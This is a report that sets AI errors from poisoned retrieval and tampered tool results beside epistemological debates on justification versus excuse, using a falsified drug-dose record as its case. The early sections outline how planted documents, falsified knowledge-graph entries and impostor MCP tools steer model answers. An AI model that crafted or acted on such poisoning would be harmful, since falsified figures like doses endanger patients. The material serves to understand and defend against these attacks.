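# Are AI outputs drawn from corrupted inputs justified, or only excused?

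## What is a corrupted input, and what exactly is being judged?

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Those patterns are stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which do not normally change between questions. Developers therefore give many assistants additional information when a question arrives, such as documents from a search or figures from a database. This tends to make answers more current and accurate, but it also makes them depend on material that other people can alter.

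A corrupted input is material that someone has falsified or planted and that a system treats as genuine. An assistant can read such material correctly, draw the conclusion it supports, and still tell its user something false. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have long argued about people in that position. Some hold that a person who reasons well from deceptive evidence is justified in her false conclusion, while others hold that she is only excused, meaning that she fell short of what good belief requires but shouldn't be blamed for it. It is unclear whether either word applies to an AI system, because it may have no first-person perspective, in which things seem a certain way to a subject who can reflect on how they seem.

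### How outside material reaches a model

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a model's context, the text the model works from when it writes. A search program converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of the stored documents to compute a similarity score s(q, d) for question q and each document d. It passes the k highest-scoring documents to the model, which answers from the question and those documents. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such systems against planted documents, observes that they treat retrieved evidence as trustworthy by default. The score measures how close a document is to the question's subject, so a false document can score highly. In one attack the paper describes, each planted document has a part that makes the search find it and a part that carries the false answer.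 In the simplest version, the first part just repeats the expected question.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages: the outside sources, indexing them into searchable pieces, searching and ranking, assembling the chosen passages into the model's context, writing the answer, and delivering it. To produce a false answer, an attacker can plant or edit documents before the search, tamper with the query or the ranking during it, or use text inside a retrieved passage to steer the model afterwards. The attacker can do this without altering the model or the user's question. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 cover attacks made before the search. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, find similar weaknesses in automated fact-checking, where an attacker can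 interfere with how evidence is created, stored, retrieved, ranked or used.

A tool result is what a database, program or service returns when a model calls it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer first gives the model a schema, which describes what the tool does and what form its inputs take. The model then emits a structured request, other code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model either answers or makes another request. For tools that a developer has written, the model receives the schema and the result, but doesn't have access to the code that runs the tool or any database behind it.

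Several programs may stand in that gap. The US National Security Agency, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes the most common standard for connecting models to tools. A request passes from the model through a client library and a server to the tool, and the result returns by the same route. The agency warns of implicit trust, where one agent accepts another's output as valid without checking it. It also describes name collisions, in which two tools from different sources have similar names and an outside server's response can displace the real one. A false figure can therefore come from an altered record or from an impostor tool that never read the record, and the model may receive the same text in both cases.

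A model could avoid all this by refusing to rely on tool results, but that would defeat the purpose of having tools. As *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) points out, tools help because a model can base its later steps on information it did not have before, and because of that same dependence, the model has to judge when to trust, discount or ignore what they return.

### The dosage case

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that can query a database of drug records. The maximum daily dose of a certain drug is 40 mg, but during the night an intruder changes the figure in the drug's record to 400 mg. A nurse then asks the assistant for the maximum daily dose. The assistant queries the right record, copies the figure correctly, and tells the nurse that the maximum is 400 mg. In the basic version of the case, nothing else in the conversation or from the assistant's training is evidence against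 the figure.

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) stages attacks of much the same form on AI agents that consult a knowledge graph, a database of linked entries, here about a large body of software. In one scenario, the attacker only falsifies properties of a single existing entry, and the agent concludes that somebody has repaired a security flaw. The entry itself is old and legitimate, so its origin doesn't reveal the tampering. In the paper's general definition, G is the graph, T is the tool through which an agent A queries it, and A(T(G)) is the agent's conclusion. An attack replaces G with G′ such that A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G)), while A's reasoning over G′ stays internally consistent. In the dosage case, A(T(G)) is 40 mg and A(T(G′)) is 400 mg.

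Internal consistency is a weaker condition than faultless reasoning, though. In another of their experiments, the researchers planted a record of a safety check that did not exist in the software, and let the agent see work logs that did not mention the check. The agent kept its conclusion on the ground that not every change gets logged, which is consistent but not obviously good reasoning. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that false tool results often reach the final answer, sometimes after the model has questioned them. The dosage case excludes such lapses by stipulation to isolate the philosophical problem, but a real incident may include them.

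Two other errors would give the nurse the same false figure. In a misreading, the record correctly shows 40 mg but the assistant misreports it, perhaps by taking a number from a neighbouring line. In a hallucination, the database returns no figure and the assistant produces one that nothing in the input supports.

| Error | True maximum | Figure the assistant receives | Figure it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
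| Corrupted input | 40 mg | 400 mg | 400 mg |
| Misreading | 40 mg | 40 mg | 400 mg |
| Hallucination | 40 mg | none | 400 mg |

The nurse cannot distinguish these using only the answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) lists what a user takes on trust when an assistant reports three emails from a colleague about a deadline: that the assistant called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that the description fits them. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. In the dosage case, the equivalent claims are all true, but the database contained false information.

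Researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly than the table does, and they do not always classify the dosage case the same way. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an output as hallucinated when it is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treat factual error as a separate failing. By this definition, a misreading is an "intrinsic" hallucination, one that conflicts with the input, and the dosage case is not a hallucination. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it conflicts with the document. On a strict reading, an assistant that set the falsified record aside and told the nurse 40 mg would also be hallucinating.

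*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a claim that is false relative to a reference world, which is whatever has been chosen as the truth for the task, under a stated policy for settling conflicts between sources. The 400 mg answer is therefore correct if the reference is the hospital's database, but a hallucination if the reference is what the drug does to patients. The paper's retrieval example assumes that the retrieved documents are factually correct, but here the intruder has made that assumption false.

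The label alone is little help in judging whether an answer is justified, and the narrow usage in the table is more useful. An assistant that hallucinates has no evidence for its figure, and one that misreads has evidence for a different figure. The available evidence supports the false answer only when the input is corrupted, which is why anyone would consider calling that answer justified.

### A pharmacist with the same record

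Suppose a human pharmacist takes the assistant's place, looks up the same falsified record and tells the ward 400 mg. Epistemologists would call her belief *justified* if it meets the epistemic norm that governs it, meaning the standard for what to believe when the aim is to get at the truth. If the norm is to believe what her evidence supports, she has met it. If it is to believe only what is true, or only what she knows, she has broken it through no fault of her own. Much of the dispute is over which norm is right.

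An *excuse* removes blame for breaking a norm without showing that anyone met it. Suppose a notice beside the figure now warns that the record failed its overnight check. A pharmacist who sees the notice ought to stop, but one in the twentieth hour of a shift after a train crash doesn't take it in and passes on 400 mg. She should not have believed the figure, but her exhaustion excuses her. An *exemption* applies to someone or something that cannot be blamed at all because it lacks the needed capacities. A pharmacist delirious with fever who mumbles the number off the screen is exempt while the delirium lasts. The pharmacy's label printer, which prints 400 mg on the box, is permanently exempt. "Blameless" covers the justified, the excused and the exempt, so showing that nobody can blame an assistant does not establish that its answer was justified.

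A *defeater* is information that removes the support a belief or output would otherwise have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of adding a spoonful from a bowl labelled "sugar" to your coffee and tasting salt. You had good reason to believe the label until you drank. The entry mostly associates the notion with the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. If the pharmacist finds a printed leaflet that gives the maximum as 40 mg, she has a rebutting defeater, because the leaflet is a reason to think the figure is false. If the computer department calls to say that someone broke into the database overnight, she has an undercutting defeater, because the record is no longer a reason to believe the figure, even though the call gives her no reason to prefer another.

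However, the break-in had already happened before anyone called the pharmacist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes propositional defeaters, which are facts that would undo a person's support for a belief if she learned of them, from mental state defeaters, which are already among her beliefs or experiences. Before the call, the pharmacist has only a propositional defeater. Philosophers introduced propositional defeaters mainly to explain why a well-supported true belief can fall short of knowledge. It is a further claim that a fact she has never heard of makes her belief unjustified.

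Philosophers use *warrant* in more than one sense. Some treat it as nearly a synonym of justification. Alvin Plantinga used it for whatever must be added to true belief to make knowledge, and in that sense the pharmacist could be justified and still lack warrant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists justified belief, warrant and knowledge as distinct but related concepts. From here on, this report uses a narrower sense, in which an output is warranted if it was epistemically proper to issue it. For the pharmacist, the question is whether she should have told the ward 400 mg. The answer could differ from the verdict on her belief, since telling a ward may require a second source even when believing does not.

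### Output, process, system, people

When the error is discovered, someone at the hospital will probably say that the assistant did nothing wrong. That statement could be about any of four things.

The question could be about the output, meaning the sentence the nurse read. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that we can assess a model's output as a claim to knowledge without assuming the model has beliefs, by checking whether the claim's confidence matches the system's evidence. If a model outputs that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday without access to any tracking data, the claim is unjustified, whatever happens inside the model. By that test, the 400 mg answer does fairly well because the system had a record as evidence, even though the answer was false and could kill a patient.

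The process consists of the query, the reading and the inference that led from question to answer. In the dosage case, none of these steps was mistaken. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way humans do. They add that on a reliabilist view, which ties justification to reliable ways of reaching the truth, a system could produce justified outputs without understanding truth. On such a view, whether the output is justified depends on the process, so we have to decide whether the process includes the database.

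The system is the assistant itself, including its standing dispositions, and a single run without errors is little evidence about those. An assistant that passes on whatever a tool returns would make no error in the dosage case, but it would pass on 400 kg just as readily. Some of the false results that Yang and colleagues fed to their models were absurd, such as one that gave the number 11 as the name of Germany's chancellor, and the models sometimes adopted answers of that sort. A system can therefore be badly built even though it made no error that night.

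Finally, we can judge the people who built or deployed the assistant. The intruder is at fault on any view, but somebody also decided who could write to the database. In common set-ups, according to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, every tool connection shares one database session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone who can log in can change a record. The NSA adds that many installations leave out authentication altogether and keep logs with too little detail to trace what happened. If the hospital ran its database like that, its managers did something wrong, even though the assistant's process was faultless. If the intruder got past good access controls, the managers may have done nothing wrong, even though the nurse's screen still shows 400 mg.

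A defective process can also produce a true output. Suppose the assistant receives the falsified figure and drops a zero when copying it. The nurse then reads 40 mg, which is true.

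## Is a reasoner justified who draws sound conclusions from false data?

The pharmacist who reads 400 mg off a falsified record makes no mistake in her reading or her reasoning. Philosophers have mostly approached her kind of case through the new evil demon problem, which involves a more extreme case where all of someone's experience of the world is misleading. Descartes's original problem was how to rule out that a powerful demon is feeding us false experiences. The new problem is whether someone deceived in this way would be any less justified than we are, assuming that we are not deceived.

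### Two people with the same experiences

*Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (Lehrer and Cohen 1983) introduced the problem in print, and *Justification and truth* (Cohen 1984) developed it. Lehrer and Cohen imagine that a demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable without our noticing. Our experiences and reasoning would be the same as they are now, and Lehrer and Cohen conclude that we would be just as well justified in our beliefs.

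Later versions usually compare two people, whom Graham calls Norma and Vicki in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* (2024). Norma walks around a park and sees it accurately, while Vicki floats in a vat of nutrients and a computer gives her the same experiences. The two are alike in every non-factive mental state. A mental state is factive if being in it guarantees that its content is true. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that it is raining unless it is, but believing that it is raining or seeming to see rain is non-factive. So Norma and Vicki share their beliefs, their apparent perceptions and memories, and their habits of inference, but only Norma knows that there is a tree in front of her.

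The pharmacist also has an imaginary counterpart, who works in a hospital where the drug's true maximum is 400 mg and nobody has tampered with the record. She sees the same screen, has the same memories of the database being reliable, and draws the same conclusion. She knows the maximum dose and the first pharmacist doesn't, but it is hard to point to anything she did better.

Lehrer and Cohen explain the verdict by the purpose of justification. When we call a belief justified, we evaluate how well the believer has pursued the truth. An improbable accident doesn't spoil that evaluation, especially if the believer had good reason to think that no such accident had happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* quotes Cohen as adding that a person whose belief suits the available evidence is not responsible for "circumstances beyond his ken".

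Lehrer and Cohen qualify their verdict. They grant that there is some reason to say that the demon's victims are less well justified than they think, and they separate two kinds of justification to allow for it. A belief has *personal* justification if it is probable given everything the person accepts, and *verific* justification if it remains probable after we delete the person's errors. The pharmacist accepts that the record is genuine, and on that assumption 400 mg is probably right. Once we delete this false assumption, her belief loses its support, so she has personal but not verific justification.

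### Goldman's condition and the argument against it

Lehrer and Cohen used the demon to object to reliabilism, which ties justification to reliability. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain why some beliefs are justified without using words such as "evidence" or "good grounds". He argued that any such account has to mention what causes a belief. He suggested that during the Watergate affair, somebody may have been so blinded by the aura of the presidency that he could not doubt Nixon even after the most damaging evidence came out. That inability did not justify his belief, because the belief had a bad cause.

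As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Goldman's condition, a person S's belief that p is justified if and only if:

- (a) the processes that produced it are reliable in the kind of environment where S formed it, and
- (b) S has no further reliable process that would have led S not to believe p, had S used it as well.

Clause (b) could matter in the pharmacist's case. If a printed guide to drug doses is on the shelf behind her, checking it would have stopped her from believing the 400 mg figure. It is debatable whether an unopened book gives her a process that she "has", so we will assume there is no book.

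The argument against the condition is short:

1. The demon's victims have as much justification for their beliefs as we have for ours.
2. Their ways of forming beliefs are thoroughly unreliable.
3. So an unreliable process can produce a justified belief.

If our own beliefs are justified, lines 1 and 2 entail line 3, which contradicts clause (a). A reliabilist therefore has to reject line 1, find a sense of "justified" in which line 1 is compatible with reliabilism, or find a sense of "reliable" in which line 2 is false.

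Line 2 is much less secure for the pharmacist than for Vicki. Suppose the database holds ten thousand records and the intruder altered one. Consulting the database is still a highly reliable process, and the pharmacist satisfies clause (a) although her belief is false. If we instead describe her process as "consulting this record after the break-in", it gives a wrong answer every time. Reliabilists need a way to choose between these descriptions, but on the broader one the dosage case is not a counterexample to their view.

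### Denying the intuition

Some reliabilists reject line 1. Graham, following Ernest Sosa, calls this the "heroic" response. Its defenders say that the purpose of epistemic justification is to be a good route to truth, and that Vicki's perceptual beliefs have no chance of being true. They usually grant that she is rational, but suspect that their opponents confuse rationality with justification.

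Critics reply that this is too harsh. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, anyone who calls the victim unjustified seems committed to calling her irrational, irresponsible or blameworthy. Yet she reasons as carefully as we do, and anyone who calls her irrational should be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong. A heroic reliabilist can avoid this commitment by saying that the victim is unjustified but excused, because she could not have known the relevant facts.

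It is also unclear how widely people share the intuition. Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, judges from the literature that most professional philosophers have it. He cites experiments by John Turri in which non-philosophers' assessments of beliefs tended to favour the other side, and responds that expert judgement deserves more weight on a technical question. That may be so, but Graham notes that many of the experts who find line 1 obvious use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably. Heroic reliabilists can accept line 1 if "justified" means "rational" there, so agreement among philosophers supports line 1 less than it appears to.

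### Reliable in which circumstances?

Most reliabilists have tried to accommodate the intuition. Goldman himself proposed in 1986 that a process counts as reliable if it would be reliable in *normal worlds*, meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe perception is a good guide to our surroundings, so perception is reliable in normal worlds, and Vicki's beliefs can be justified even though her world is abnormal. Presumably we also believe that hospital databases are mostly accurate, which would support counting the pharmacist as justified too.

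Goldman gave the view up two years later. Graham lists several difficulties with it, including whose beliefs determine what is normal, and which of their beliefs do so. If those beliefs contain a hidden contradiction, no world fits them all and nothing is ever justified. Goldman also described a counterexample, which he credited to Cohen. In some possible world, clairvoyance waves are as real as light is here, and the inhabitants use them to detect what is around them. Their beliefs could surely be justified, even though clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds.

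Sosa and Juan Comesaña judged beliefs by two standards of reliability. A belief is *apt-justified* if it comes from an intellectual virtue, roughly a good way of forming beliefs, that is reliable in the circumstances where the believer uses it. It is *adroit-justified* if it comes from one that is reliable in our actual world. (Since 2007, Sosa has instead called a belief apt only if it is true because of the believer's competence.) Vicki's beliefs are adroit-justified but not apt-justified, so on this proposal she shares one kind of justification with us.

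According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman objected that ordinary people do not switch between two sets of circumstances when they call beliefs justified. Graham raises a different problem, which is that "our actual world", like "here", depends on who is speaking. We speak truly when we call Vicki's beliefs justified, but she speaks falsely if she says "my beliefs are justified", because perception is unreliable in her world. This strange result doesn't affect the pharmacist, because she lives in our world. The standard is the same whether she or we apply it, and by that standard her belief is adroit-justified.

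### Two senses of "justified"

In 1988 Goldman distinguished two kinds of justification instead of redefining reliability. A belief is *strongly* justified only if a reliable process produced it. It is *weakly* justified if an unreliable process produced it but the believer is blameless for holding it. The demon's victims have weak justification, which is meant to explain why we are inclined to call them justified.

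Laurence BonJour objected that this proposal gives people in the demon's world one kind of justification and us another, while the intuition, he wrote, is that they are "at least as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a repair that drops unreliability from the definition of weak justification, so that both our beliefs and the victims' would be weakly justified. But weak justification would then be nothing more than blamelessness, which a brainwashed believer may also have.

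Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguished between justified believers and justified beliefs. On their view, a *person* is justified in believing something when her believing it isn't due to some defect in her. Her *belief* is justified when neither it nor the way she formed it has a defect that should lead her to give it up. They held that the intuition about the demon concerns persons and reliabilism concerns beliefs, so the two do not conflict. This "personal" justification is not Lehrer's, which depends on what a person accepts. If the pharmacist's process was unreliable, she is justified in believing the 400 mg figure, but her belief is not justified.

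This view is attractive for the question about the assistant because it parallels the distinction between judging a system and judging its output. Its main difficulty is an argument by Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel that "S is justified in believing p" entails "S's belief that p is justified". If they are right, the verdict on the pharmacist is a contradiction. Bach and Engel could avoid the contradiction by calling the person something else, such as "reasonable", but then they would no longer accept line 1 as most people understand it.

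### Deception that begins after thirty years

Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer questioned whether the victim could be our mental twin. They drew on the popular view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her environment. Suppose a community uses the word "gold" for a metal that looks like gold but has a different atomic structure. When someone raised there says "that is gold", she has a different thought from ours. Similarly, someone whom a demon has deceived since birth has never dealt with trees or tables, so she does not have our thoughts about them. For Majors and Sawyer, justification requires reliability in the believer's *home world*, meaning the environments that give her thoughts their content. If someone does share our thoughts, her ways of forming beliefs can be reliable in that sense.

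Comesaña had already pointed out that a view about content cannot remove the problem by itself, because the deception might begin late in life. Suppose a woman lives in a normal environment until she is thirty and acquires the same thoughts as anyone else. Then a demon starts to make her hallucinate. She notices nothing and forms beliefs as before, but most of her new beliefs are false. Intuitively, she is no less justified than she was the day before the hallucinations began.

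This switching case is the closest human parallel to the dosage case. Someone deceived since birth has never had a reliable source, whereas the pharmacist has used the database for years with good results. Her experience made it reasonable to trust the record this morning, and the break-in did not erase that experience. However, the demon corrupts everything the woman sees, while the intruder changed only one figure, so the pharmacist's methods remain mostly reliable. The pharmacist could also have telephoned the manufacturer, whereas the woman has no uncorrupted source to consult. That makes it easier to fault the pharmacist for not checking the figure, if she had any reason to check it.

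A home-world reliabilist can say that the woman's beliefs are still justified, because her ways of forming them were reliable where she acquired her thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this awkward, because it seems to require that the demon's decision "moved" her out of her home world while she stood still. She would also be correct in thinking "my beliefs since my birthday are justified" but mistaken if she inferred that reliable processes produced them.

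Tyler Burge reached the same favourable verdict with a different argument. He ties justification to reliability in *normal circumstances*, roughly those in which a perceptual system came to represent the things it does. On his view, somebody who leaves those circumstances without realising it keeps her justification. Graham agrees with the verdict but calls Burge's argument for it a non sequitur. Even if justification requires reliability in normal circumstances, a heroic reliabilist can say that a person loses her justification as soon as she leaves them. Graham compares the Scottish banknotes in his wallet, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in New Jersey. In the same way, reliability in normal circumstances might not justify a belief formed outside them.

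Graham divides warrant, his word for justification, into grades. A perceptual belief has the lowest grade if it comes from a system that is working normally and has the function of forming true beliefs reliably. The next grade also requires normal conditions, and grades above that require that the belief be true as a result. Vicki's beliefs have only the lowest grade. She is like a car on a garage lift, which may be in perfect working order although it cannot take anyone anywhere. The standard for a car's working order depends on what cars do on the road, and Graham thinks the standard for normal working in perception likewise depends on perception having got things right in the conditions that shaped it. He therefore treats the lowest grade as a real form of justification, even in the vat.

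For Graham, justification depends on the history that Comesaña brought in. A person whose perception was once reliable keeps some justification after the demon strikes. But if our own world turned out to have been a demon world all along, he says, our experiences would not justify our beliefs about it at all. Lehrer and Cohen disagree, holding that we would be just as well justified if the demon hypothesis were true. Graham states his grades for perception, but if we extend them to the use of records, the pharmacist has only the lowest grade.

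### The internalist conclusion

Ralph Wedgwood drew a more general lesson from the demon case. For any condition, such as reliability, that does not depend on a person's non-factive mental states, we can describe a victim who fails to meet it but shares all those mental states with someone who is justified. If the two are equally justified, the condition is not necessary for justification. The argument then counts against every externalist theory of justification and supports internalism.

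Egeland defends a version of internalism called *mentalism*, which holds that facts about justification *supervene* on non-factive mental states. This means that two people who are alike in those states cannot differ in what they have justification to believe, or in how much justification they have. Other internalists appeal to what a person can discover by reflection, which may not be the same thing. Egeland argues by inference to the best explanation. Norma and Vicki seem equally justified, and the simplest explanation is that they have the same non-factive mental states.

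Egeland also gives an example without a demon. Claire collects ancient artefacts and clearly recalls that the people who sold them to her seemed honest. But many of the sellers are swindlers, and her Viking ring is a replica. Egeland holds that her belief that the ring is Viking is no less justified than it would be if the sellers had been honest and the ring genuine. Claire is very like the pharmacist, because other people have deceived her about one thing and the rest of her picture of the world is largely accurate. If Egeland is right about her, the internalist verdict doesn't depend on science-fiction cases.

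The step from the examples to mentalism is more doubtful. Clayton Littlejohn objected that two people can both be justified without having the same reasons, or equally good ones. Suppose Claire's counterpart Blaire bought a genuine ring from an honest seller. Blaire knows her seller is trustworthy, and that fact is part of her evidence. Claire's seller isn't trustworthy, so it seems Claire can't have the corresponding fact as evidence. The examples might then show only that both women are justified, and Blaire might be more justified than Claire.

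Egeland replies that false propositions can be evidence, and that the false proposition that the seller is trustworthy supports Claire's belief just as well as the true one supports Blaire's. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains that if false propositions can be evidence, a person's evidence might be inconsistent. An inconsistent set of propositions entails everything, so it is difficult to see how it could support one conclusion over another. If a pharmacist had one record that gave 40 mg and another that gave 400 mg, she would need a principled way to decide which figure belonged to her evidence.

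### How much evidence does the deceived person have?

Timothy Williamson proposed that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, considers this the best theory of evidence available. The theory fits what scientists and lawyers cite as evidence, such as the fact that the oceans are growing warmer or that the defendant's DNA was on the weapon. It counts facts like these as evidence even though people have to infer them. It also allows people to share evidence, since a whole jury can know the same fact, whereas nobody can share a private experience.

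The demon is its hardest case because Vicki knows almost nothing about the world outside her, and so has far less evidence than Norma. If both believe that the planet is warming, Norma can rely on many known facts about glaciers and ice sheets, while Vicki has none. Williamson at first replied that Vicki still knows how things *appear*, and that this knowledge supports her beliefs. But John Pollock and Joseph Cruz hold that people rarely form beliefs about appearances. When people see a red wall, they believe that there is a red wall, without also forming the belief that there appears to be one.

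Kelly turns this into an objection by comparing two victims whose beliefs about the world follow their experiences equally closely. One also forms beliefs about how things appear, and the other does not. On Williamson's reply, only the first has evidence for her beliefs about the world, although the extra beliefs seem to make no difference to how reasonable she is. Kelly does not regard this as decisive, because a defender of Williamson could say that someone whose beliefs follow the appearances closely enough thereby knows how things appear, even without having beliefs about them. By 2023 Williamson held instead that the victim's evidence does not support her beliefs, and that we judge them favourably because they come from good cognitive dispositions in bad circumstances. Kelly thinks the earlier reply was better.

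The pharmacist is much better off than Vicki here. She knows that the screen shows 400 mg, which anyone in the room can confirm, and that the database has usually been right. Even if only what she knows counts as evidence, her evidence strongly supports the false figure. Her counterpart in the honest hospital has one more piece of evidence, that the maximum is 400 mg, but she learned it from the same screen. The evidence they share includes the fact that the screen shows 400 mg, but not that the hospital's staff entered that figure, which is false in the pharmacist's case and so isn't part of her evidence.

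Norma has more evidence than Vicki, but that does not settle whether Vicki is justified, since one can hold, as Williamson now does, that only true beliefs are justified. Kelly rejects that view. His own theory, which the abstract of *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) calls "a liberalized form of externalism", counts known facts about the world as evidence but does not limit evidence to what a person knows. Radically deceived people can therefore often have justified beliefs about their surroundings. Kelly accepts the drawback that very different things then count as evidence. Norma still has evidence that Vicki lacks, so his view may not satisfy anyone who agrees with BonJour that the two are exactly equal.

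### Verdicts on the pharmacist

The table applies these theories to the basic dosage case, with one altered record, years of accurate service and no sign of tampering. Most of the theories were developed for perception, so applying them to a database takes some judgement.

| Theory | Is the pharmacist justified in believing 400 mg? |
|---|---|
| Goldman's condition of 1979 | Yes, if her process was consulting the database; no, if it was consulting the altered record |
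| Reliability in normal worlds | Yes, if our general beliefs include the accuracy of such databases |
| Strong and weak justification | Weakly, if her process counts as unreliable; otherwise she may be strongly justified |
| Apt and adroit justification | Adroit-justified; apt-justified only if her process was reliable in the circumstances |
| Home-world reliability | Yes, if consulting such records was reliable in the environment that gave her thoughts their content |
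| Personal and doxastic justification | She is; her belief is not, if her process was unreliable |
| Grades of warrant (Graham) | To the lowest grade only |
| Mentalism (Egeland) | Yes, exactly as much as her counterpart with an honest record |
| Evidence as knowledge (Williamson) | Her evidence supports the figure, but Williamson now denies that any false belief is justified |
| Liberalised externalism (Kelly) | Yes, though her counterpart has more evidence |

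## Can a belief be unjustified and still excused?

Some philosophers deny that the pharmacist's belief about the dose is justified. They still have to explain why it would be unfair to criticise her, and they usually say she has an excuse for breaking the norm of belief. This reply matters most to philosophers who think a belief is justified only if it is knowledge, a view known as J=K. J=K implies that no false belief is justified, however carefully someone formed it, so its defenders have to appeal to excuses much more often than reliabilists do.

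### Agnes and Bertrand

The distinction between justification and excuse comes from ethics and criminal law. In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin described two ways to defend someone accused of doing something bad. We can justify the action by accepting that the person was responsible but denying that it was bad, or we can excuse the person by admitting that it was bad but denying that they were fully responsible. Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* restates this in terms of reasons. An action is justified if there was sufficient reason for it, and excused if there wasn't but it would still be inappropriate to blame the person.

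Littlejohn's *A justification for excuses* compares two people who use force. Agnes uses it against a man who is attacking her. Bertrand, who has similar information and abilities, uses it against a man who only appears to be attacking him. Agnes is justified, but Bertrand is at best excused. A bystander who gets involved should help Agnes but stop Bertrand, because the man Bertrand hits has done nothing to lose his right not to be attacked.

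Marcia Baron disagrees with this description. She holds that objective features of the situation have no bearing on whether an action is justified, so Bertrand could be as justified as Agnes. Littlejohn replies that Baron would probably have to deny that the innocent man had a right not to be attacked, since a right implies that other people have a duty to respect it. It would then be hard to explain why Bertrand owes the man anything afterwards.

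The two defences may also be more closely related than Austin's contrast suggests. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (Edwards 2025) considers the view that a person is justified only if she has an undefeated reason for her action and would have had an excuse if she had lacked that reason. Agnes meets both conditions, because if the attack had been an illusion she would have been excused, as Bertrand is. On this view, Bertrand lacks only the reason. If Agnes had instead hit the man out of spite, without noticing that he was about to stab her, she would have had a reason to hit him but no excuse in its absence, and therefore no justification.

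The same distinctions can apply to beliefs. In *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner holds that anyone who claims to be justified in doing or believing something claims at least to have reasons for it. He separates guiding reasons, which bear on what a person ought to do or believe even if she overlooks them, from explanatory reasons. The figure on the screen explains why the pharmacist believes that the maximum is 400 mg. The dispute is over whether she ought to believe it on the basis of that figure.

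### Williamson's three norms

Timothy Williamson has developed the most detailed version of the excuse reply. As Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, sets it out, a basic norm generates two further norms:

- **The primary norm, N,** sets the standard in some area of conduct. For belief, it is that one ought to (believe p if and only if one knows that p).
- **The secondary norm, DN,** is that one ought to have "a general disposition to comply with" N, or in other words to be the sort of person who complies with it.
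- **The tertiary norm, ODN,** is that one ought to do "what someone who complied with DN would do in the situation at issue".

For promises, the primary norm is to keep them, the secondary norm is to be a promise-keeper, and the tertiary norm is to act as a promise-keeper would on this occasion. Being a promise-keeper, or acting like one, matters because it usually leads to kept promises. Only complying with the primary norm gives someone a justification. Someone who breaks the primary norm but complies with the tertiary norm has an excuse, and Williamson thinks the excuse is usually much better if she also complies with the secondary norm.

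The pharmacist breaks the primary norm, because her belief that the maximum is 400 mg isn't knowledge. Assuming she is generally careful about what she believes, she complies with the secondary norm. She also complies with the tertiary norm, because a person disposed to believe only what she knows would have trusted the database. On Williamson's account, therefore, her belief is unjustified but excused. The table compares her with three other pharmacists.

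| Pharmacist | Primary norm | Secondary norm | Tertiary norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, reads a genuine record | Complies | Complies | Complies | Justified |
| Careful, reads the falsified record | Breaks | Complies | Complies | Excused |
| Usually careless, but checks the falsified record this time | Breaks | Breaks | Complies | Excused, less fully |
| Usually careless, guesses 400 mg | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | No excuse of this kind |

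Williamson doesn't claim that all excuses work like this. He mentions grief as a quite different kind of excuse, and exhaustion is probably another.

### Littlejohn's argument from rights

Littlejohn also accepts J=K, but he starts from cases like Bertrand's. He points out that most people react favourably to the demon's victims, much as they do to Bertrand, who would have no excuse if he had been reckless or cruel. The reaction therefore can't show that someone has met a norm, and Littlejohn acknowledges that it can't show she has broken one either. We need some other way to find out which norms govern belief.

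His argument for an objective norm can be put in four steps:

1. Bertrand's use of force was not justified, because it violated an innocent man's right not to be attacked.
2. A justified belief justifies the actions that it makes rational.
3. Bertrand's belief that he had to use force made it rational for him to do so.
4. So Bertrand's belief was not justified.

Agnes's corresponding belief can be justified, even though her information was similar. The difference is whether the other man was really attacking. This is *objectivism* about justification, the view that justification depends partly on the facts of a person's situation and not only on how things appear to her. The argument also applies to the pharmacist. A patient has a right not to receive ten times the maximum dose, and the pharmacist's belief that 400 mg is safe would make it rational for her to give that much. If Littlejohn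 is right, her belief isn't justified.

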